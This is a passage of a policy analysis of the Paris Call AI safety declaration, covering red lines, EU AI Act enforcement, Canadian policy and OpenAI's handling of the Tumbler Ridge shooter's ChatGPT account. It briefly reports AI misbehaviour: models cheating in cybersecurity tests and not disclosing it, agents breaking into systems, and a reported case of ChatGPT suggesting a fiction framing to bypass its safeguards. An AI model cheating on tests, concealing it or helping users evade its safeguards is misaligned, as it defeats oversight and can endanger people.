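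CeSIA contrasts this with Europe's rules for large aeroplanes, which run to 1,389 pages. A failure that could bring down the aircraft must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, equivalent to less than one such failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The manufacturer doesn't choose that limit, and the European Union's aviation safety agency checks compliance. The agency's pilots also take part in the test flights.

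The Paris Call's best answer to CeSIA is its clause on "strict compliance" with national safety standards. That would be a good answer if the authorities had set firm limits.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks. But CeSIA says the law does not require independent evaluation, and that developers "grade their own homework" against thresholds of acceptable risk they chose themselves. If CeSIA is right, a company that promises to comply strictly with the law in EU countries such as France, Finland and the Netherlands is promising to respect limits it set itself.

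Since 2 August, however, the European Commission has been able to have models evaluated, order corrections and impose fines, so it could challenge a company whose threshold was too lax. In July CeSIA, six other European organisations and researchers including Bengio wrote to the Commission's president, urging her to enforce the rules diligently. CeSIA has also objected to self-assessment elsewhere in the law. Its *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, from November 2025, attacked a Commission proposal to let suppliers exempt their own systems from the "high-risk" category without registering the decision publicly. CeSIA said this would make them judge and party in their own case.

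### Can anyone write the limits down?

The comparison with aircraft also shows a weakness in CeSIA's position. Engineers can work with a figure like one in a billion because they have decades of data on how engines, wings and control systems fail, but nobody has comparable data on AI models that help to make weapons or escape from their developers. *AI risk thresholds*, a paper by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations for the February 2025 Paris summit, concedes that AI safety is less mature than industries whose thresholds rest on experimental evidence. It proposes setting interim thresholds and continuing to revise them.

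Like the Paris Call, the Global Call doesn't name any red lines. When a critic complained online that the central question was what the lines were, Segerie replied that the exact wording was "pretty finicky" and would have to be worked out in a dedicated negotiation. He wrote that including a specific line in the statement would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project" and that even the core team was unsure of the wording.

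It would be unfair to call this hypocrisy, because campaigners ask governments to negotiate limits, and only governments have the power to adopt them. But Segerie's explanation applies equally to the diplomats in Paris, who also needed many signatures quickly on a subject where nobody was sure of the wording. If a petition could not get enough signatures with one specific red line in it, a text that needed the approval of nine governments and several rival companies would probably not have been approved with one either.

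The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but stresses that it endorses none in particular. The table compares five examples from the *Appel mondial* with what the Paris signatories agreed. The last column is a judgement of how easily an outsider could check each one.

| Possible red line | Nearest equivalent in the Paris Call | Could an inspector check it? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system that cannot be shut down at once if humans lose control of it | Developers promise shutdown mechanisms for models within their control | Largely, by ordering a drill at the developer's site |
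| No system that can copy itself without human permission | Loss of control is a named risk | Yes, in a sealed test environment, though a failed attempt proves little |
| No deployment of systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction | Misuse for such weapons is a named risk | Partly: testers can measure the help, but someone must say how much is too much |
| No uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Cyber misuse is a named risk | Partly: "uncontrolled" is open to dispute |
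| No AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons | None | Hardly, since no nuclear power will open its command system to inspectors |

The rule about shutdown is the most useful one for judging the Paris text because it is short, an inspector could test most of it, and the developers who signed in Paris have already promised the shutdown mechanisms it would require. The signatories could have turned that promise into a red line just by adding that nobody may build a model without such mechanisms. They could therefore have written at least one checkable limit in November. Other examples are much looser. One would forbid finding and exploiting software flaws at a rate that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles", which lawyers could interpret in conflicting ways.

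The campaigners say that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each of six workshops they held in five countries: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. They read this as a sign of potential agreement. It is weak evidence, because the campaign convened the workshops and much of the field already talks in these categories. The Paris signatories name the first three areas but do not address the harder question of how much of each risk is too much.

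Companies' own safety policies could help with that. OpenAI, for instance, has said it would halt further development above a critical level of hacking ability until its safeguards met a set standard. The campaigners propose to harmonise and tighten such definitions. Government officials could start from the companies' wording, and the companies would find it awkward to call their own thresholds unworkable.

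### Is a red line any use without inspectors?

In July, CeSIA wrote that defining what is off-limits "is not enough if there is no architecture to enforce it". It was describing its work on red lines for a model treaty that the Future of Life Institute published. By that standard, the Paris Call would still have been too weak if the signatories had added a list of thresholds but no way to enforce them.

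Two weapons treaties that the campaign cites as precedents give some support to this view. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 set up an inspectorate, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, all of the stocks that countries declared. Inspectors make cheating harder and more embarrassing, but countries can still hide weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin in 2017.

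A red line has some value even if nobody checks compliance, because employees, journalists and rival companies know what to look for. A worried engineer can say that the company has crossed a line it accepted, instead of only saying that a model seems dangerous, which the employer can dispute. The whistleblower channels that governments promised in Paris would be more useful if whistleblowers had a clear rule to cite.

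The IAEA is a more complicated model than the slogan implies. It publishes nuclear safety standards and sends expert missions to power stations, usually at the host country's request, and countries can ignore its advice. It also works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries that joined the non-proliferation treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let inspectors measure it. If the figures don't match, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council. CeSIA mentions both standards and inspections, but only compulsory inspections would make an AI agreement enforceable, and even they have limits. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later.

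AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material, which is scarce and can be measured, because anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them. CeSIA acknowledges that nuclear plants and data centres obviously differ and claims only that some of the tools would carry over. Inspectors could find a large data centre, which uses as much electricity as a city. But they would have to run tests to learn what the models inside can do, and the tests are not fully reliable. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every leading model it examined tried to cheat in cybersecurity exercises, and that the models did not always disclose it afterwards.

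The campaigners suggest an existing network of government AI institutes could take on part of the work. The Paris signatories mention the same network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as a way to make test results more comparable. Moving from comparing results to checking compliance would not be a huge step, but the members would have to agree to be checked.

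There are also narrower options than a world inspectorate. In the summer Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that an industry-funded body under American supervision should test the most powerful models. It would be modelled on the body that polices American financial markets. The Trump administration was reportedly studying something similar. Such a body could start sooner than a treaty organisation and would have direct authority over most of the leading developers. But the companies would be paying their own examiners, and other countries would have to trust the US government to share what it learned.

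### Would it bind the United States and China?

An agreement among the governments that signed in Paris would leave out the two countries that produce most frontier models. In New Delhi, the American representative, Michael Kratsios, said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. CeSIA replied that an American veto need not stop anyone else.

The *Appel mondial* offers two precedents for going ahead anyway, the 1997 treaty against landmines and the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons. Neither is very encouraging. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty, so it has not removed any warheads. The landmine treaty did far more, since most of the world stopped making and laying mines. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of it, and Finland, which signed the Paris Call, left it in January 2026 because it feared Russia. Governments tend to drop such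 restraints when they feel threatened by a country that never accepted them, and many governments see AI as a matter of national security.

Unlike landmines, AI models come from private companies that want to sell them abroad, which helps CeSIA's case. A group of rich countries could bar any model that had not passed inspection, and American developers would have to accept the tests or lose those customers. EU rules already work this way, applying to every developer that sells in Europe, wherever it is based. Such an agreement could cover Google and Meta, which did not sign in Paris.

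This plan has two weak points. First, Washington can also withhold models, as it did in June when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest ones, and a government that fears losing access will be reluctant to threaten a ban. Second, restricting market access has little effect on models that anyone can download. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. CeSIA noted that the company had published no safety evaluation.

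After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would discuss guardrails, particularly ways to keep the most powerful models away from people who would misuse them. CeSIA compared this to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and argued that even selfish governments would have reason to cooperate if criminals could overwhelm their defences. China has meanwhile founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries have joined it, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, and it may produce its own international standards. Countries outside the two blocs could then face two sets of standards, and a developer could pick the less strict one.

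CeSIA admits that diplomacy is better suited to nuclear arsenals, which take decades to build, than to AI, which changes within months. This helps the defenders of the Paris Call, because a treaty with inspectors would take years to negotiate and ratify, while the signatories can start on a common testing method now. But that defence works only if they do start, and they have set no date for doing so.

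### Why did LawZero back the text?

Bengio's organisation, LawZero, supports the declaration, as Stanciuc reported. The Canadian government lists it as a supporter without giving its reasons. Bengio's record makes it unlikely that he and CeSIA disagree about the goal. He signed the Global Call and described red lines as "a crucial step towards preventing unacceptable AI risks". He also signed July's letter to the European Commission, and he and CeSIA helped write a plan for countries to pool computing power, data and talent, which the Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented.

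The most likely explanation is a difference over tactics. Campaigners who endorse a weak text can hope for a seat at the next meeting and can hold the signatories to what they did promise, while public criticism makes it harder for ministers to treat the job as finished. AI Safety Connect, like LawZero, signed the Global Call in favour of binding red lines and then supported the Paris text, which has none. A group can also support a text it considers too weak, so supporters and critics may disagree less than they appear to.

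Safety advocates had a similar argument about CeSIA's own campaign. Under an online announcement, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, one commenter was disappointed that the organisers had not mentioned the risk of human extinction. Another agreed but wondered whether extinction was too vague a risk for such a document. CeSIA had left out the most alarming claim and every specific prohibition, and it gained hundreds of eminent signatories. In November, Macron's drafters similarly gave up stronger wording for wider support, and CeSIA objected.

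## Why did coverage of Canada's signature point to Tumbler Ridge?

CeSIA compared the Paris Call with treaties that governments have yet to write, whereas critics in Canada pointed to Tumbler Ridge. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* was online by 10 November 2026. Its description includes the advice to "Go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge" for anyone who wants to know how well the AI industry's voluntary standards work. The quotation marks suggest that somebody said this in an interview, but the description names no speaker and does not indicate that the families themselves had commented on the declaration.

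The argument behind the remark is that voluntary standards failed at Tumbler Ridge, so there is little reason to trust the ones OpenAI accepted in Paris. OpenAI had seen a user's violent conversations months before she attacked a school. It did not call the police, because no government had told it when to call and its own rule did not require it.

### The shooting and the banned account

Tumbler Ridge is a small town in northern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. This account comes from the Canadian Press report in CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The attack also injured 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose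 Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. Her conversations had involved scenarios of gun violence, according to Simon Fraser University's notice *AI governance in the wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company did not tell the police, and she opened a second account and kept using the chatbot. OpenAI has acknowledged all of this. In the spring its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police to the banned account.

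OpenAI made that decision under its own rule. According to CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, OpenAI's staff debated what to do, and the threshold for telling police was credible and imminent planning. OpenAI evidently decided that the account did not meet that threshold. Both conditions exclude many cases. A reviewer can reasonably doubt that a teenager's violent scenarios amount to a credible plan. And someone who writes about shootings in June and commits one in February may never look like an imminent danger in between to a reviewer who sees only the chats.

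### What is still in dispute

Many of the worst claims about the case come from British Columbia's lawsuit or from two articles in the American magazine *Mother Jones*. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) summarises the lawsuit. The table separates these claims from what OpenAI accepts. The RCMP (Royal Canadian Mounted Police) is Canada's federal police force.

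| Claim | Who makes it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 and did not tell police | OpenAI accepts it | Undisputed |
| The shooter got round the ban with a second account | OpenAI accepts it | Undisputed |
| OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP, and the company's leaders refused | British Columbia, in its lawsuit | Unproven |
| A telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack | British Columbia, in its lawsuit | Unproven |
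| ChatGPT advised the shooter to get past its safeguards by calling shooting scenarios fictional | Mother Jones, in September | Reported; the chat logs may settle it |
| ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and suggested improvements | Mother Jones, in November, citing unnamed sources | Reported; the chat logs may settle it |

The claim about the reviewers matters most for the argument over voluntary standards. If the province is right, the employees who had read the conversations wanted to warn the police, and managers with other concerns overruled them. Otherwise, the staff may just have applied a poorly written rule. CIPPIC's mention of an internal debate is consistent with both accounts.

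The claim about the telephone call is harder to judge. Police would have had eight months to act on a warning, but they would also have needed legal grounds to act on what a teenager had typed to a chatbot. A court deciding whether OpenAI caused the deaths will probably require more than evidence that a call "could have prevented" them.

OpenAI has said little in public about the allegations. When the province sued, a spokesperson called the shooting an "unspeakable tragedy" and said the company was committed to working with governments and law enforcement and to improving safety. In court, OpenAI has argued that the case also concerns local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools.

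### What OpenAI promised afterwards

News of the banned account broke later in February. Within two days Altman had met Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, and David Eby, British Columbia's premier, according to *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026). Altman offered to report threats directly to the RCMP, review accounts the company had previously flagged, steer distressed users towards help, and give Canadian experts access to OpenAI's safety office.

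OpenAI then told the Canadian government in an open letter that it had already changed its procedures and would have reported the shooter's exchanges under the new ones. It promised a direct contact for Canadian police so that it could quickly pass on cases with "potential for real-world violence", a much lower bar than credible and imminent planning. The News International reported that the company has also pledged to get better at detecting banned users who return, which addresses the second account.

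These promises are more specific than most of the Paris Call. A journalist can ask the RCMP, for example, whether it has a named contact at OpenAI. But OpenAI still sets and applies the threshold, and can raise it again without telling anyone. CIPPIC complained that OpenAI had yet to provide a plan for meeting its goals, and argued that this gap between commitment and implementation makes enforceable legal duties necessary.

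Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, goes further, arguing that Altman was offering internal changes as a substitute for government oversight and that by late March the approach was working. If he is right, a voluntary commitment can do harm as well as too little good, because it takes pressure off legislators. The evidence for this is mostly timing. Ottawa had no binding AI law before Altman made his offers, so they can't have caused that gap, though they may have made it easier to prolong.

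### Where the lawsuits stand

The first suits came from victims and their families. paNOW's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) reported that the same Vancouver law firm announced 30 more in early September on behalf of survivors and witnesses. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the new total against OpenAI and Altman at 37. The plaintiffs allege that the company was negligent in not reporting the shooter to police. According to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation, and called its conduct inexcusable and disgraceful.

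The plaintiffs sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In mid-September the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It said the province's interest in the case "far outweighs" California's (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also said that the witnesses and records are in the province, where a court could more easily compel evidence.

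OpenAI wants the case heard in Canada, but the province disagrees. On 21 September Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, announced that the province had filed its own suit in the federal court in San Francisco, a plan it had first announced in July. She said the case belonged there because OpenAI's decision not to report was made in the United States. Potential damages are probably part of the reason too, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering and American juries are often more generous. British Columbia has said any proceeds would support the town, including a new school to replace the one where the shooting took place.

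Sharma also said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history. The province's independent privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce certain documents for a separate investigation. OpenAI asked the provincial supreme court to review that order, as Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported on 30 October.

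On 3 December the California judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December. OpenAI had wanted them sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the RCMP's continuing investigation and an American statute that protects electronic communications. Corley found that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest, and that OpenAI had not shown that the statute covers ChatGPT. She exempted conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives and other weapons, as the plaintiffs had requested. CP24's report mentions no decision on OpenAI's request to move the cases to Canada.

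During this dispute, OpenAI promised in Paris to disclose its models' "known risks". The two positions don't contradict each other, because one person's conversations differ from a description of what a model can do. But the dispute gives some idea of what happens when a company doesn't want to disclose something. A provincial government asked and got nothing, while a judge with the power to compel disclosure considered the company's reasons and rejected them. The Paris Call doesn't give anyone the power to compel disclosure.

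### How well does the comparison fit?

The comparison with Tumbler Ridge fits best on who decides. In June 2025 OpenAI wrote the rule on warning the authorities and judged whether it applied, with no outside check. The Paris Call leaves developers in much the same position over outside testing, which they support "where appropriate". The families had no say in what counted as credible or imminent, and learned of the rule only after the attack.

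But OpenAI may well have followed its own policy. By its own account, the company considered the case, found that it fell below the threshold for reporting, and banned the user. An inspector checking whether OpenAI followed its policy might have passed it. If so, a lack of enforcement was not the main problem, because OpenAI would not have reported the user even under strict enforcement of that policy. The case supports CeSIA's demand for common limits set by someone other than the company more than it supports the demand for inspectors.

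Sharma alleges in a lawsuit that the reviewers wanted to act and the leadership stopped them. If so, an outside check might have helped, provided someone could have heard the reviewers' side.

The dangers are also different. The Paris signatories wrote mainly about what frontier models might do at scale, such as helping to make biological weapons or escaping their developers' control, whereas Tumbler Ridge involved one user of a consumer chatbot. A government trying to prevent another such case would look at how chatbots respond to people in crisis, how companies detect users they have banned, and when companies call the police, and it would not need a shared repository of stress tests to do so.

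A duty to report people also has drawbacks that a duty to report a runaway agent lacks. Suppose ten million people in a country use chatbots, and each year one in 10,000 of them writes something that a cautious reviewer would pass on. The police would receive 1,000 reports a year, nearly all of them about novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress who would never hurt anyone. Some of those people might stop confiding in a chatbot, or in anyone. OpenAI's old threshold was probably too high, but it was a response to a real problem, which a legislature will also face when it sets a new threshold.

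Tumbler Ridge is also a single case, and a selected one, because the public may never hear about an attack that police prevented after a company warned them. It shows that relying on a company's discretion can end terribly, but not how often that happens or whether a legal duty would have worked better.

### Would the Paris text have changed anything?

Even if OpenAI had signed the declaration before June 2025 and meant to honour it, it could have stayed silent about a user's preoccupation with shootings. In the most relevant clause, the signatories only recognise the value of sharing information about incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The clause may not even cover such a case. A preoccupation with shootings is a precursor signal in ordinary English, but the phrase follows "serious cyber and AI control incidents" in a passage about "cascading systemic risks",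 and lawyers usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in the light of the specific items before it. On that reading, a precursor signal is something like an agent probing a bank's defences.

If Mother Jones is right that ChatGPT explained how to get past its own safeguards, the passage on "circumvention of safeguards" applies more directly, but in that passage developers only acknowledge a risk.

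The promised whistleblower channels are the most plausible way a concern at OpenAI could have reached the RCMP. A reviewer who disagreed with the decision could in theory have reported it through a confidential Canadian channel, if Ottawa had built one that accepted reports from abroad. As with the Medicare break-in, though, the reviewer would have had to present the concern as a "systemic" risk. One user's threats would hardly qualify, but a threshold that repeatedly missed dangerous users might.

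Governments also recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for "large-scale damages", including where harm crosses borders. OpenAI and British Columbia are now arguing over almost exactly this, since the decision was made in one country and the deaths occurred in another. The declaration won't help Corley resolve it. Eight deaths are plainly large-scale to a small town, but it isn't clear that the governments would count them that way.

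The Paris Call would almost certainly have made no difference in June 2025, largely because it was written to address other dangers. That is not a fault in a declaration on frontier risks. The criticism is fairer when aimed at the Canadian government, which had years to deal with ordinary harms from AI and had mostly relied on voluntary standards for those too.

### A stopgap that outlived the law

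In September 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, launched a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI. He said in Montreal that it would "build safety and trust as the technology spreads", according to infonews.ca's *Ottawa rolls out voluntary code of conduct for AI*. About a dozen organisations signed at first, including BlackBerry, Telus and Cohere. Cohere signed the Paris Call three years later.

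Champagne meant the code as an interim measure while Parliament considered the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. The code then became the main federal means of holding AI companies to account, according to the AI Governance Tracker website. By March 2025 the code had 51 signatories, including six that Champagne announced that month in the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025).

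It is unclear whether the lost bill would have helped Tumbler Ridge. It would have required those responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to notify a minister if its use caused or was likely to cause material harm, with fines for failing to do so. OpenAI had no such duty. But the notice would not have gone to the police, and Parliament never settled which systems counted as high-impact. Officials had also said that the law would take effect in 2025 at the earliest, so it might not have applied by June 2025 even if Parliament had passed it.

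The voluntary code probably had no bearing on the case either. Its signatories agree to pursue six broad outcomes, including safety, transparency and human oversight, but none is about warning the police. The AI Governance Tracker names eight signatories, and OpenAI is not one of them. The "voluntary standards" that Global News described are therefore best understood as OpenAI's own internal rules.

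Even so, Canadians have seen a government introduce a voluntary scheme as an interim step towards a law that never passed. Bélisle-Pipon made this connection two weeks after the shooting. "This case is not simply about one company's misjudgment," he said in the university's notice, which also notes that Ottawa had abandoned bills on AI and harmful online content. When Paris signatories describe their text as laying "foundations", a Canadian reader has some reason to ask when binding rules will follow.

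A change of prime minister had also made regulation a lower priority. Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau in March 2025, a month after JD Vance spoke against AI regulation in Paris. Carney signalled a new approach, but the details were still vague in December 2025, according to rdnewsNOW's *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025).

Carney launched a national strategy, "AI for All", in June 2026, four months after the shooting. In *What Will Canada’s AI Strategy Mean for Jobs and Safety?*, Phan Nay (2026) asked Taleeb Noormohamed, Solomon's parliamentary secretary, about subjects including safety and public opposition to data centres. A few days later, Marx (2026) argued in *On AI Safety Concerns, Mark Carney Is Out of Step with Canadians* that the public was right to be concerned and that Carney and his ministers were treating its reluctance as ignorance. Marx's piece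 is an opinion column, and a government can promote AI literacy without thinking its critics ignorant. But after Tumbler Ridge, ministers could hardly argue that people were worried only because they didn't understand the technology.

Since the old bill died, Parliament has passed Bill C-16, which deals with sexual deepfakes among other things, and Bill C-25, which covers AI-enabled misinformation in elections. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* lists both and describes rules for social media services and chatbots, intended to protect children and make platforms more accountable. The chatbot rules are the most relevant to Tumbler Ridge, because the shooter had told ChatGPT she was a minor. The government has also introduced Bill C-36, on privacy and consumer data, which has had its first reading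 in the House of Commons, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*.

Some Canadians want a law aimed specifically at AI companies. A witness before a House of Commons committee asked for modern privacy law first and then an AI transparency act, citing OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooter as an example of why people distrust AI (Government of Canada Publications). Sharma made a similar point when she announced the province's suit against OpenAI, saying the case "highlights the urgent need for strong national safeguards" (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*).

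### The government's defence

Ottawa argues, in part, that one country of 40 million people can't control companies based elsewhere. According to paNOW's *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026), Solomon said in September that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety, after Carney had spoken to other leaders. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that Canada backed the September call for control of frontier models that week, while the United States was rejecting any push to regulate. The September call was stronger than the text Carney signed in November, so the government can fairly say it has asked for more than it got.

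Canada has also worked with individual countries. On a visit to London in October, Solomon renewed a partnership with Britain on AI security. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada announced the renewal in *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testers of frontier models, so it is a useful partner for Canada, which has promised common evaluations. The danger those evaluations address is a real one for Canada. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, links its report on the Paris Call to an article about an AI that tried to hack the country.

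The Canadian government is spending $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to its paper on transparency. It is also developing a certification scheme to help people and businesses identify responsible AI systems, and renewing funding for work on AI standards. These measures could help Canada meet its Paris commitments, which include publishing evaluations in a common format, because the government needs staff who can carry out those evaluations. But an institute that tests models would not have read Van Rootselaar's conversations, and certification affects only companies that want it.

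Officials have also defended voluntary codes in general. In testimony available on openparliament.ca, Mark Schaan, a senior federal official, told a Commons committee that Canada's code for generative AI was "extraordinarily helpful". He presented it as a way for industry to commit to good practice while standards bodies work out how companies can show their customers that they comply. This argument is reasonable for a company like Cohere, whose business customers can read a standard and switch suppliers. It is weaker for the residents of Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's decision affected them even though most were not choosing an AI supplier.

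The government also has mixed interests. BetaKit, which calls Cohere a "Canadian champion", links to a report that Canada will invest up to $1.6 billion in the company. Ottawa would then be promising to hold frontier developers to strict standards while owning, or at least financing, one of them. That gives Canadians a reason to want the standards in a law, where a minister can't quietly relax them, although plenty of governments regulate industries they also fund, and doing so need not corrupt anybody's judgement.

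Nothing in the Paris Call prevents Canada from going further. Carney signed a promise to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set. A rule on when a chatbot company must warn the police would be such a standard, and Parliament could apply it to every company that serves Canadian users without the agreement of other signatories.

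## Can existing laws enforce what the declaration promises?

Existing laws can enforce some of the promises in some places. The European Union and California already require developers of the most capable models to disclose risks and report serious incidents, and New York is due to follow on 1 January 2027. Unlike the Paris Call, these laws let a public authority seek fines from companies that break the rules. The laws are weaker on outside testing, and none of them requires these developers to build a way to shut their models down.

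The EU's AI Act reaches furthest. Its strictest rules for developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", those so capable and widely used that their faults could harm society at large. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law.

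| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Disclosing risks | Mostly to the Commission and to firms that build on the model | To the public: a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much as in California |
| Independent evaluation | Not in the Act; expected under the Code of Practice, with exceptions | Large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators | Much as in California |
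| Reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation; a reporting tool at the AI Office | Ban on retaliation against staff who manage severe risks; anonymous channels inside large developers | General labour law only |
| Shutdown mechanisms | No duty to build them, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn | None | None |
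| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What Brussels can do to a developer

The European Commission enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office's powers escalate from demanding documents to evaluating a model to requesting changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the office can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the European market. This is formally a request, but a company that ignores it can be fined.

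The fines are large enough to matter, since a developer with worldwide sales of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with sales below €500 million, and could hurt a small developer more. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

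The European Commission's powers over outside testing go well beyond the Paris Call. In Paris, developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can make the developer switch off logging so that it can't watch the testers. They can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether those experts had any contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. If the danger is urgent and the developer appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

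But the Commission doesn't have to use these powers, so no developer is certain to face an outside test before a release. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). Even so, a few dozen officials cannot examine every important model, so they will depend heavily on what companies tell them.

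In an open letter to EU leaders, CeSIA, The Future Society and Pour Demain, another non-profit, argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The new powers make such checks legal, but the EU still has to hire people who can do them.

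### What has the Commission done so far?

So far the European Commission has mainly asked questions. It regards technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where talking is not enough, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said they mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their additional duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for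 GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, Uuk reported. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Some evidence suggests that the law has already affected behaviour. According to Euronext, EU officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their agents' break-ins before the public knew. Australia, which had no comparable law, did not hear about the Medicare break-in until September. The comparison is imperfect because the incidents were different and OpenAI did not find the Australian one until August. But in Europe the companies had a legal duty to report serious incidents and knew that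 fines were days away, which probably helped.

### What does a company gain by signing the Code of Practice?

The AI Act requires developers, in broad terms, to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the law until a European technical standard replaces it. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must demonstrate another adequate way of complying, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

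Signing therefore saves a developer from inventing and defending its own method. The Commission has also said it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, and it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Act doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. A company that tried to keep them would presumably get a lower fine, but one that signed and ignored them might get little or no reduction.

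CeSIA is right that the Act itself doesn't require independent evaluation. But developers who signed the Code's safety chapter agreed to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none. These exceptions are much narrower than "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", and the Commission can question a company that relies on them.

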